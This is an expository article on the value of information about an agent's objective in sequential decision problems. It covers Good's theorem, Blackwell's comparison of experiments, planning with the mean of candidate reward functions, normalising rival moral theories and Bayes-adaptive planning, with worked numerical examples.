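# The Value of Information About Objectives in Sequential Decision Problems

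## What does it mean to be unsure of an objective, and what is information about it worth?

The value of information about an objective is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns more about what it should achieve before acting. Decision theorists developed the idea for unknown facts, such as a rival's bid for a contract, but it also applies when the unknown is the goal itself. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, gives the example of a web assistant that recommends housing in Boston to a user whose tastes it only partly knows. It doesn't know how much extra she would pay to live on a cul-de-sac, or whether a nearby subway stop makes up for unreliable parking. The assistant can recommend something now, based on its best guess, or ask her first. Asking takes up her time, so it matters how much an answer would improve the recommendation,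 if at all.

### The decision problem and the belief

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. Transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is, and a reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) lists these components in their usual form, along with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, and the return is the sum of these discounted rewards. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

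All of this assumes a known reward function. An agent that is unsure of its reward function may instead have several candidates, any of which may be the true one, and a belief that assigns each a probability. It can still score a policy by computing the expected return under each candidate and averaging these returns, weighted by the belief. Craig Boutilier, writing about utility functions in 2003, called this kind of score "expected expected utility", since it takes one expectation over outcomes and a second over what the outcomes are worth. The average makes sense only if the candidates share a scale. If every reward in one candidate is multiplied by ten, that candidate will tend to dominate the average, although it ranks the policies exactly as before.

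A query is a question about the objective that the agent puts to a person, such as which of two apartments she prefers. To learn from the answer, the agent needs an estimate of how likely each answer would be if each candidate objective were true. It then updates its belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each candidate by the likelihood of the answer under that candidate and dividing by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. As Cohn points out, these likelihoods fully determine how a query can change the agent's beliefs. Two differently worded questions with the same likelihoods therefore have the same effect on those beliefs.

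An agent can also be unsure of the world, for instance of the transition probabilities. Cohn's formalism represents both kinds of uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible models, and the arithmetic below is the same for both. The evidence comes from different sources, however. A travel assistant can look up whether a flight is full, but no timetable shows whether the traveller minds a 5 a.m. start. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes a system that applies this distinction, sending each question either to a simulated user, to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, or to a verifier, to reduce uncertainty about the correct next action. In an MDP, an agent also learns the transition probabilities as it acts, because it sees which states follow which actions. It cannot learn which candidate objective is true in this way unless someone also shows it the rewards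 or it finds other evidence of what people want.

### A worked example

This example has two equally likely candidate objectives and three options. Each option can represent a whole policy, in which case each number is that policy's expected return under one objective.

| Option | First candidate true | Second candidate true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| B | −6 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

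A and B are each excellent for one objective and bad for the other. C is a compromise that is never the best choice for an agent that knows the objective, but without information it is the best choice here, with an expected return of 3.

Suppose a person who always answers correctly tells the agent which candidate is true before it acts. The agent then chooses A after one answer and B after the other, and receives 10 either way. The value of information is the expected return with the answer minus the expected return without it, before subtracting any penalty for asking. Here it is 10 − 3 = 7. Because the answer removes all doubt about the objective, this is the value of perfect information, and no other source of answers about the objective can be worth more.

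Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) illustrates perfect information with a construction company bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and a clairvoyant who can reveal the lowest rival bid. The company should pay the clairvoyant at most the expected profit from bidding with that knowledge minus the expected profit from bidding without it. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) had already treated the value of sample information, which usually leaves some doubt. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the concept from that book to an agent in dialogue with a user. The agent scores each possible question by the expected gain from having its answer, minus a penalty for asking, and asks the highest-scoring one if its score is positive.

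People's answers are usually imperfect. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time, whichever candidate is true. If the answer is "the first", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first candidate from 0.5 to 0.8. Option A is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, which is more than C's 3. If the answer is "the second", B is worth 6.8 by the same calculation. So the answer is worth 6.8 − 3 = 3.8, a little over half the value of perfect information.

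More generally, if the person is right with probability p, the option their answer favours is worth 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6. The agent should follow the answer only if this exceeds 3, which means p must be above 9/16, or 56.25%.

| Answer is right | Best choice after hearing it | Expected return | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C | 3 | 0 |
| 55% | C | 3 | 0 |
| 56.25% | C, tied with the favoured option | 3 | 0 |
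| 60% | the favoured option | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | the favoured option | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 100% | the favoured option | 10 | 7 |

The 55% row matters for much of what follows. That answer is real evidence. It moves the belief from 50% to 55%, and an observer who cared only about which candidate is true would be glad to have it. But the agent will choose C whatever the person replies, so the answer is worth nothing to it. (A person who is wrong often enough becomes useful again. If the answers are right less than 43.75% of the time, and the agent knows this, it should do the opposite of what they suggest.)

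### Why a free answer cannot lower the expected return

In none of these rows is the value of information negative, and the numbers were not chosen to bring that about. Write b(i) for the agent's belief in candidate i, and G(π, i) for the expected return of policy π if candidate i is the true one. Acting now, the agent can expect

max over π of Σᵢ b(i) G(π, i).

Let P(j) be the probability of hearing answer j, and b(i | j) the belief after hearing it. If the agent asks first, it can expect

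Σⱼ P(j) × [ max over π of Σᵢ b(i | j) G(π, i) ].

The agent's possible beliefs after hearing an answer, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to its present belief: Σⱼ P(j) b(i | j) = b(i). Any single policy therefore has the same expected return whether the agent averages over candidate objectives directly or over answers first. Let π* be the best policy without information. After each answer the agent could still follow π*, so the policy it picks is at least as good as π* given that answer. Acting after the answer therefore does at least as well, on average, as acting now. The argument compares whole policies, so it holds for an MDP with any number of steps. To compute the value of the information, the agent has to solve its planning problem again for every possible answer.

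The two sides are equal exactly when one policy is among the best after every answer the agent might hear. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, words the condition slightly differently, requiring the whole set of best acts to be the same for every outcome. The 56.25% row is a counterexample to that wording. A and C tie for best after one answer, and B and C tie after the other, so the sets differ, but the answer is still worthless because C is in both.

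The proof can also be shown on a graph. Let p now be the agent's belief in the first candidate. Option A is worth 16p − 6, B is worth 10 − 16p, and C is worth 3, so each is a straight line when plotted against p. The best available return follows whichever line is highest. It falls from 10 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 7/16, stays flat until 9/16, then climbs back to 10. An answer splits the starting belief of 1/2 into beliefs on either side that average 1/2. Because the curve never bends downward, the average return at those beliefs cannot be below the return at 1/2. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the general result that the value function is convex in the belief because it is the upper edge of a family of linear functions. The weak answers in the table are worthless because they leave the belief on the flat stretch.

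Philosophers usually credit the theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in a three-page note in 1967. Good was answering a puzzle that A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. A horse has one probability of winning relative to the single fact that a champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to everything known about the race. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good replied that a bettor who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by taking in free evidence, and expects to gain if the evidence might change the bet. Torsell traces the argument further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer.

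### What the proof assumes

The guarantee applies only to the average outcome. With the 80% answer, the agent gives up a certain 3 and ends up with −6 one time in five. Ahmed and Salow make the same point in *Don't Look Now*: a racing tip may mislead a bettor even though listening to it was the better choice in expectation.

The agent also calculates these averages from its own probabilities, which it must trust, but an outsider should trust the result only as far as those probabilities are accurate. Suppose the agent believes a person is right 80% of the time when the person is in fact guessing. The agent will in effect choose between A and B at random and average 2, which is worse than the 3 it would have got from C. If the person is right only 20% of the time, the average drops to −2.8.

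The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best policy. Ahmed and Salow consider this certainty essential to Good's argument. Practical systems only approximate the best policy. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant chooses among a limited number of sampled actions, and asking is guaranteed to be no worse than acting immediately only if the assistant samples enough actions.

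The options must stay the same while the agent waits. If C lapses while the agent waits for a 55% answer, the agent is left with an option worth 2.8 instead of one worth 3. The answer must also be free, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, along with money.

Finally, the answer must not change the payoffs. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first look up who the villain is. Looking it up is free, but it spoils the novel. A query could also change the payoffs if being asked changed what the person wants. If any of these assumptions fails, or if the agent does not rank policies by expected return, it may be rational to refuse a free answer.

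### Comparing sources of information

Good's theorem compares having an answer with having none. To compare two sources, Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can attain with the first whatever they can attain with the second. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second source by adding random noise to the first. For example, reversing a random third of the answers from a source that is right 80% of the time produces a source that is right 60% of the time, so no agent that maximises expected return should prefer the 60% source. The 1951 paper proves the converse only for two possible states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein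 with the equivalence for sources with finitely many outcomes and extends it to the rest. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent condition, due to DeGroot: the more informative source lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the other on every concave measure of uncertainty.

Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a cautious person answers "the first" only when certain of it, and otherwise answers "the second". This person is certain half the time when the first candidate is true and never when the second is. In the A/B/C problem, this person's answer is worth 3, less than the 3.8 from the person who is right 80% of the time. The order reverses if the choice is instead between doing nothing, which returns 0, and a gamble that returns 1 under the first candidate and −9 under the second. The gamble is worth taking only when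 the first candidate is more than 90% likely. The 80% answer never makes it that likely, so that answer is worth nothing, while the cautious person's answer is worth 0.25.

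## When can an agent plan with the average of its candidate reward functions?

To work out what an answer is worth, an agent first needs to know how well it could do without one. It therefore has to find the policy with the best average return across its candidate reward functions. It could score every policy under every candidate, but it can often find the best policy with much less computation by averaging the candidates, weighted by its belief, into a single mean reward function and planning as though that function were the true one.

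This shortcut is exact under certain conditions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved the standard result in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, while studying how to infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Observed behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so their method keeps a belief over all of them. Their Theorem 3 gives the policy to follow given that belief.

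### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the agent knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor γ of an MDP, and has a belief over its reward function. Let R be a candidate reward function, written as a vector with one number per state, and let E[R] be the mean reward function under that belief. Let V^π(s, R) be the expected return of policy π from state s if R is true, and let V*(s, R) be the highest expected return any policy could achieve from s. The loss, or regret, of π from s is V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R). The theorem states that the best policy for E[R] minimises the expected loss.

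The proof starts with one fixed policy. Let T^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π. The return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from wherever the agent goes next:

V^π(R) = R + γ T^π V^π(R), so V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1, and it equals the infinite sum I + γT^π + γ²(T^π)² + … Row s of this matrix, written w(s, π), therefore lists how many times the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The return from s is these visit counts multiplied by the rewards:

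V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R.

The visit counts depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards. So for a fixed policy, value is linear in reward, and averaging over the belief gives

E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R] = V^π(s, E[R]).

The left side is the policy's average return over the candidates, and the right side is its return under the mean reward function. They are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. The best achievable return, V*(s, R), does not depend on the agent's policy, so maximising the average return also minimises the expected loss.

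In the example with options A, B and C, an agent that plans with the mean reward function chooses C, a compromise that is best under neither candidate. An agent that solved the problem separately for each candidate would find only A and B. Planning for only the most likely candidate can also miss C. If the belief in the first candidate rose to 51%, an agent that planned for that candidate would choose A, which would be worth 2.16 on average, over C, which would be worth 3. Ramachandran and Amir also advise against using the most probable reward function, because beliefs in these problems typically have several peaks and the highest may not be representative of the rest.

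Their proof covers rewards that depend only on the state and policies that ignore the past, but the result is more general. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the same equality directly from the linearity of expectation, allowing rewards to depend on the action and next state and policies to depend on the full history. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extend the result to MDPs with infinitely many states and actions, provided both sets are compact and returns are bounded. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that it still holds under a budget constraint, such as a limit on expected fuel use. The equality holds for each policy separately, so ruling out some policies doesn't affect it for the others.

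The agent still has to compute the mean. Ramachandran and Amir did this by sampling reward functions from the belief and averaging them. In their experiments on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the resulting policies lost substantially less return than those from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, which returns a single reward function.

### Losses from several start states

The published theorem makes a stronger claim, that the best policy for the mean reward function minimises the expected p-norm of the losses "for all p". Ramachandran and Amir put the losses from all the states into a vector and measure its size with the p-norm, which raises each loss to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the plain sum. Larger values of p give more weight to the largest loss, and with p = ∞ only the largest loss counts.

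That is true for p = 1, since the expected sum of the losses is the sum of the expected losses, and the policy minimizes each expected loss. It is also true for every p if only one start state matters, because the vector then has one entry. With more start states, it can fail for other values of p. In the following counterexample, the two candidates are equally likely, and the agent makes one choice, X or Y, in whichever state it starts.

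| Start state | Choice | Loss if first candidate true | Loss if second candidate true | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Y1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | X2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Y2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.55 |

The mean reward function favours X1 and X2, which have the lower average losses. Under either candidate, one of these choices loses 1 and the other loses nothing, so the expected largest loss is 1. X1 and Y2 lose 1 and 1.1 if the first candidate is true, and nothing if the second is true. Their largest loss is therefore 1.1 or 0, and its expected value is 0.55.

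X1 and Y2 do better because their losses fall under the same candidate, where the norm of the two losses is less than their sum. The proof shows that the policy minimises the expected loss from each state, and from this it concludes that the policy minimises the expected norm. That does not follow for p above 1, because the norm also depends on which losses occur together. With p = 2, the expected norm is 1 for X1 and X2 and about 0.74 for X1 and Y2. With p = 1, the values are 1 and 1.05, so the mean reward function gives the right answer. Replacing 1.1 with a number close enough to 1 produces a counterexample for any p greater than 1.

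For most purposes the error matters little, because an agent normally starts in one state, or in a state drawn from known probabilities, and the expected loss is then an ordinary weighted sum. The error would matter to someone who installed the same policy at two sites and cared only about the worse result.

### Rewards the agent never observes

The theorem doesn't require the agent to see its rewards, but it does assume that the agent sees the state. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) also drops this assumption. In its example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to an anti-malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She cares about whether the donation works, but she will probably never see the result.

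In Kosoy's setting the agent has a joint belief about the transition probabilities and the reward function, and its observations may reveal only part of the state. She defines the "perceived effective reward" after a history h of actions and observations as the expected true reward at that moment, given the history:

ER(h) = E[ R(s) | h ].

Averaging the effective reward over the histories a policy might produce gives the expected true reward at each step. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under the effective reward as under the true one, so an agent can maximise the effective reward instead. However, the effective reward depends on the whole history, because earlier observations may be evidence about the objective. If they provide no such evidence and the agent sees the state, the effective reward is the mean reward function.

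Replacing the true reward with the effective reward does not preserve regret. Kosoy describes an agent with two actions, one of which always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent does not know which action is which, and its observations are always the same. The starting state is worth ½, so the effective reward is ½ at every step whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is 5. An agent that knew which action was which would get 9.5, so the true regret is 4.5. Under the effective reward, the best possible return is also 5, so the regret appears to be zero.

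The same thing happens with A, B and C. C achieves the highest return under the mean reward function, which is 3, so it has zero regret under that function. Compared with an agent that knows the objective, C has an expected regret of 7, which is the value of perfect information. The mean reward function is enough for choosing what to do now, but an agent that keeps only the mean can no longer calculate the value of a question about the candidates.

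### When the equality breaks down

Planning with the current mean assumes that the agent's belief about the objective will not change before it acts. If the agent will learn which candidate is correct before it has to choose, it can expect a return of 10, while a plan that commits to C gets 3. Planning with the mean also assumes that the aim is to maximize expected return. Suppose A returned 20 instead of 10 under the first candidate. Its average would be 7, so it would rank highest under the mean reward function, but someone who could not accept any chance of −6 would still want C.

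The proof also relies on the visit counts being the same under every candidate, which requires the transition probabilities to be the same too. For example, an agent might face two rooms, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, where each is equally likely to be the valuable one. A lever always takes the agent to the valuable room, so pulling it is worth 10. But an agent that averages the transitions and the rewards separately will expect to land in each room half the time, value each room at 5, and conclude that the lever is worth 5. It would choose a certain 7 over pulling the lever. It would also calculate 5 for a lever that always led to the worthless room, when the true value is 0.

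The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Here the number of visits to a room is high exactly when the room is valuable, and averaging visits and rewards separately discards that correlation. Kosoy's effective reward keeps it by taking the agent's history into account. Once the agent has pulled the lever and ended up in a room, the history implies that this room is the valuable one, so its effective reward is 10.

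Handing a decision to a person who knows the objective is a more ordinary case with the same structure as such a lever, because what the person does next depends on which candidate is true. An agent that averaged the candidates separately from its predictions of what the person will do would undervalue the handover. Kosoy gives a different example, in which a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The right way to sort a gold ball depends on how gold behaves physically, so uncertainty about the world is also uncertainty about the reward.

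If the transition probabilities are uncertain but independent of the rewards, the agent may average the rewards but must still keep the transition models separate. Consider a machine that pays 1 per step while it runs, and is equally likely to run forever or to stop after one payment. With a discount factor of 0.9, these possibilities are worth 10 and 1, or 5.5 on average. Averaging the transitions instead gives a machine with a 50% chance of stopping after each payment, which is worth only about 1.8. Independence is itself a substantive assumption, and *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) has to state it explicitly to extend its results to unknown rewards.

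Planning becomes much harder when the candidates come with different transitions. Grand-Clément notes that with shared transitions the problem is an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. With different transitions, finding the best average return is NP-hard even for two equally likely models, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The agent may also need to remember its history, because each transition it observes is evidence about which model is true. For the same reason, *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that the usual value function no longer gives the value of being in a state. That value also depends on how likely each model is when the agent gets there.

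### Averaging functions, not parameters

Designers often describe the candidate reward functions with a few parameters, but averaging those parameters can lead to a different plan from averaging the functions. Suppose a robot has to leave a parcel at one of two doors, at opposite ends of a ten-metre corridor. The reward is 10 for leaving it at the correct door and 0 for leaving it anywhere else. The unknown parameter is the position of the correct door, which is equally likely to be 0 or 10 metres. The average position is 5 metres, so a robot that plans with it will leave the parcel halfway along the corridor, where both candidates give a reward of 0. The mean reward function gives a reward of 5 at each door and 0 elsewhere, so a robot that plans with that function will leave the parcel at one of the doors.

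If the penalty grew with the square of the parcel's distance from the right door, the best place to leave it would be halfway between the doors. The penalty there would be 25, compared with an average of 50 at either door. The mean reward function gives the correct answer in this case too. Averaging the parameters is always safe when the reward is linear in them, as when a flat's score is a weighted sum of its rent and travel time and only the weights are unknown.

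Schwarzer and colleagues avoid parameters. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it predicts the reward at any state from the behaviour it is shown. Training penalises squared error, and the mean is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, so the predictions converge to the mean reward function given enough data and a flexible enough network. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it at a goal, the team showed the network only gestures towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. The method sometimes failed where the labelled states did not cover places the policy could reach, because the inferred reward then had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

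### Putting the candidates on one scale

The average is also only as good as the scale the candidates share. In the A/B/C example, multiplying the first candidate's returns by ten changes the agent's choice:

| Option | First candidate, multiplied by 10 | Second candidate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −6 | 47 |
| B | −60 | 10 | −25 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 16.5 |

A now wins easily. The agent behaves just as it would have done if its belief in the first candidate had risen from 1/2 to 10/11. The value of perfect information changes as well, from 7 to 8. (Adding a constant to all of one candidate's returns is harmless, because every option's average moves by the same amount.)

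In some problems the candidates share a unit from the start and need no adjustment, as when each one expresses a tenant's tastes in dollars of monthly rent. Behaviour alone may not determine the unit. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. Doubling every reward and halving α leaves these probabilities unchanged, so an agent can infer the scale of the person's rewards from behaviour only if it already knows α.

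A prior can also favour some conclusions without anyone intending it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that one policy can be more likely than another to be optimal before any evidence comes in, even when the prior treats all values between −1 and 1 as equally likely for each reward. They propose limiting the values and advantages that the rewards produce, which removes the imbalance in the environment where the person was observed, but not necessarily in a new one.

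The problem is most severe when the candidates are rival moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory scored in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same stakes, so it will dominate a weighted sum just because of its units.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to set the scale. Ted Lockhart suggested rescaling each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance of the scores instead, on the principle that theories in which the agent has equal confidence should have equal influence. In the A/B/C example, either method undoes the multiplication by ten, so C ranks first again.

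Equalising ranges and normalising variances give different results when a theory sorts almost everything into two groups. In the article's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Equalising the ranges makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so her 1% confidence in the absolutist theory is enough to forbid the lie. Variance normalisation gives such two-group theories less weight relative to theories in which most options score about the same.

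*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests five methods against four conditions, and only range normalisation meets them all. Variance normalisation fails the condition that duplicating an option should make no difference, although the post accepts that this matters less if the agent can weight the options. The post also notes that the gap between a theory's best and average scores is what an agent choosing at random would give up to find out that the theory was true. Equalising that gap would give every candidate the same value of information in this sense, but the variance article rejects the method because it gives more weight to a theory with a few terrible options than to its mirror image with a few wonderful ones.

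All of these methods need a set of options over which to measure the spread. Measuring it only over the options currently available can produce circular choices. For example, three equally likely theories might rank three options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. When only two options are available, equalising the spread makes every theory's preference equally strong, so the choice becomes a majority vote. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Measuring the spread over every option the agent might ever face avoids this problem, but few agents could carry out the calculation. A more basic objection, which the variance article acknowledges, is that more may be at stake under some theories than others, and giving them equal influence would misrepresent them.

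Another approach is to find something the theories agree on and set the scale there. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* reviews several versions and finds that all of them face objections, some significant. The result depends heavily on the point chosen. The variance article compares total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by wellbeing per person. Total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice that affects population size if the scales match for worlds with one inhabitant, and average utilitarianism does if they match for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that a fixed exchange rate between a total and an average makes no conceptual sense. It finds a version of the same problem in proposals to let theories bargain or vote in an imaginary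 parliament.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, would base the scores on the desires of the person who is choosing. In his example, a lottery winner is 40% confident in a moral theory that scores a malaria charity at 1,000 and family at 10, and 60% confident in one that scores them at 40 and 60. The average scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for family. Dividing the first theory's scores by 100 preserves its ranking but changes the averages to 28 for the charity and about 36 for family, which puts family ahead. Makins would ask the winner how much they would want each option if each theory were true. The answers share a scale because they are all one person's desires. An artificial agent would need someone to supply those desires, so the person who specifies its candidate reward functions would still have to judge how their scores compare.

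Some theories may rank options without specifying how much better one is than another, so they can't be averaged. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* recommends a partial solution from the philosopher William MacAskill. The agent averages the theories that can be compared into one theory, then uses some other method to decide between that theory and the rest.

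## What changes when the agent expects to learn more about its objective?

If an agent's belief about the objective won't change, the agent can use the mean reward function to choose its actions. But an agent can often expect to learn more. For example, a household robot may get an answer to a question it asked an hour ago, or see its owner undo something it has just done. An agent that expects to learn more has to plan for what it will know later as well as what state it will be in.

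### Planning over states and beliefs

With a fixed belief, the highest return the agent can expect from state s satisfies the usual planning equation for an MDP, where R̄ is the mean reward function:

V(s) = max over a of [ R̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the belief b can change, the value depends on the belief as well as the state:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R̄_b(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′, o | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ].

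Here R̄_b is the mean reward function under b, o is any evidence about the objective that arrives with the next state, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on that evidence. The sum now runs over pairs of next state and evidence.

The agent still uses the mean reward function to score the present step, because it takes this step before it learns anything more. The mean it maximises later will depend on what it has learned by then, so no single mean fixed at the start gives the right plan. If no evidence could ever change the belief, b′ would equal b and the second equation would reduce to the first.

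In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) study this kind of model, a Bayes-adaptive MDP, for agents that see their rewards as they act. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that is usually the best food nearby, but in one case out of ten a neighbouring bush is better. A caterpillar that gives enough weight to later rewards should check the bush, because it can stay there if it finds food and otherwise return to the weed for good. If it discounts the future steeply, it should stay on the weed, and it will never learn whether the bush was better. Many standard learning algorithms, including Q-learning and policy gradient methods, act as though their current beliefs were fixed, so they give no weight to what the caterpillar would learn by checking the bush.

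### Waiting for the owner

Suppose the agent with options A, B and C can also wait. Waiting costs 1 and keeps all three options open, and with probability p the owner reveals the true objective in the meantime. An agent that learns the truth gets 10. An agent that hears nothing can still take C, which is worth 3. Ignoring discounting, waiting once is worth

10p + 3(1 − p) − 1 = 2 + 7p.

This is more than 3 when p exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. An agent that plans with today's average will not wait at any value of p, because it assumes that its belief will still be 50% after the wait. It therefore expects to take C anyway and get 2 by waiting instead of 3 by acting now.

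If the owner says nothing, the agent can wait again. Silence is equally likely under both candidates here, so the agent's belief does not change and it faces the same choice as before. An agent that waits until the owner tells it which candidate is correct loses 1/p on average while waiting, then receives 10.

| Chance that the owner speaks at each step | Take C now | Wait once | Wait until told |
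|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 1/7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 25% | 3 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 100% | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Both ways of waiting have the same break-even point, but above it the patient agent does better unless the owner is certain to speak.

### The value of reward information

The 7 in the formula is the value of perfect information. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines the same quantity for an MDP. With V*(s, R) again as the best return from state s under R, the value of reward information is

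VOI(s) = Σᵢ b(i) V*(s, Rᵢ) − V*(s, R̄).

The first term is for an agent that learns the true reward function in state s before it acts, and the second is for an agent that never learns it.

Turner's proof that this quantity is never negative is Good's argument for the case where each answer names one candidate:

Suppose an agent assigns probability b(i) to each possible reward function Rᵢ, and let R̄ = Σᵢ b(i) Rᵢ be the average reward function. If the agent will learn nothing more about its objective, it should choose the single policy π that maximizes expected value under R̄. If it will learn the true reward function before acting, it can choose the best policy for whichever Rᵢ is true. Its expected value from state s is therefore at least as high when it expects to learn the reward function: V*(s, R̄) = max over π of Σᵢ b(i) V^π(s, Rᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ b(i) [ max over π of V^π(s, Rᵢ) ] = Σᵢ b(i) V*(s,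 Rᵢ).

The first equality is the averaging theorem. The inequality holds because the agent on the left has to use one policy for every candidate, while the agent on the right can pick a new policy for each. (The dissertation also has a corollary that the best achievable return is concave in the reward function. That is a slip, since the lemma behind it implies that the return is convex. If it were concave, information about rewards could never help.)

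Turner leaves open when this value is small. *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2012) gives part of the answer by proving that if two reward functions never differ by more than ε, the best returns under them differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). So if every candidate is within ε of the mean reward function, learning the true reward function is worth at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

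Lidayan and colleagues use "value of information" differently, to mean the change in an agent's prospects due to what it has already learned. This change can be negative. A caterpillar that has found the bush empty and gone back to the weed expects less than it did when it hatched, although checking the bush was the right decision.

### Uncertainty without expected learning

However unsure an agent is of its objective, if it expects no future observation to change its belief, it will act exactly as if the average of its candidate utility functions were its known objective. Michael Cohen makes this point in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* to argue that the intuition that uncertainty about the objective makes an agent cautious is slightly wrong. He concludes that the intuition is really about expected information gain, which he measures as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence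 between the agent's belief some steps from now and its belief today. (The post is dated March 2023, but a review of AI alignment work from 2018 and 2019 links to it, so Cohen probably wrote it in 2019.)

The waiting example supports this. When p is zero, the agent takes C at once, even though it is as uncertain as it can be between two candidates. It chooses C only because C has the highest average payoff, not because C looks cautious. With other payoffs, a gamble could have the highest average. The prospect of learning gives the agent a reason to wait, though not always a sufficient one, as the example of the worthless 55% answer showed.

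Cohen adds that the expected information gain goes to zero "pretty fast" as the agent acts. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed in the comments that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but pointed out that the theorem Cohen cited gives a limit but not a rate. Cohen replied that he believed the gains had a finite sum over all time, and so must shrink faster than 1/t. The 1/t claim doesn't quite follow, because the gains could come in increasingly rare bursts, but a finite sum is enough to support the underlying worry. With finitely many candidates, the expected gains over all steps can't total more than the entropy of the starting belief, which is one bit for two equally likely candidates. Once there is nothing left to gain, the agent has no more reason to wait, and it acts on whatever average it has reached.

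For this reason, Cohen thought the agent would need to understand the true utility function well by the time it stopped learning. Shah thought an approximate understanding would be enough for many purposes. For example, a household robot does not need to find the best possible cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

### Why the full problem is hard

An agent that plans over states and beliefs is solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the true reward function, which doesn't change. The agent observes the rest of the state and any evidence about the objective. Its belief captures everything in its history that bears on the reward function, so it can base its decisions on the current state and belief alone.

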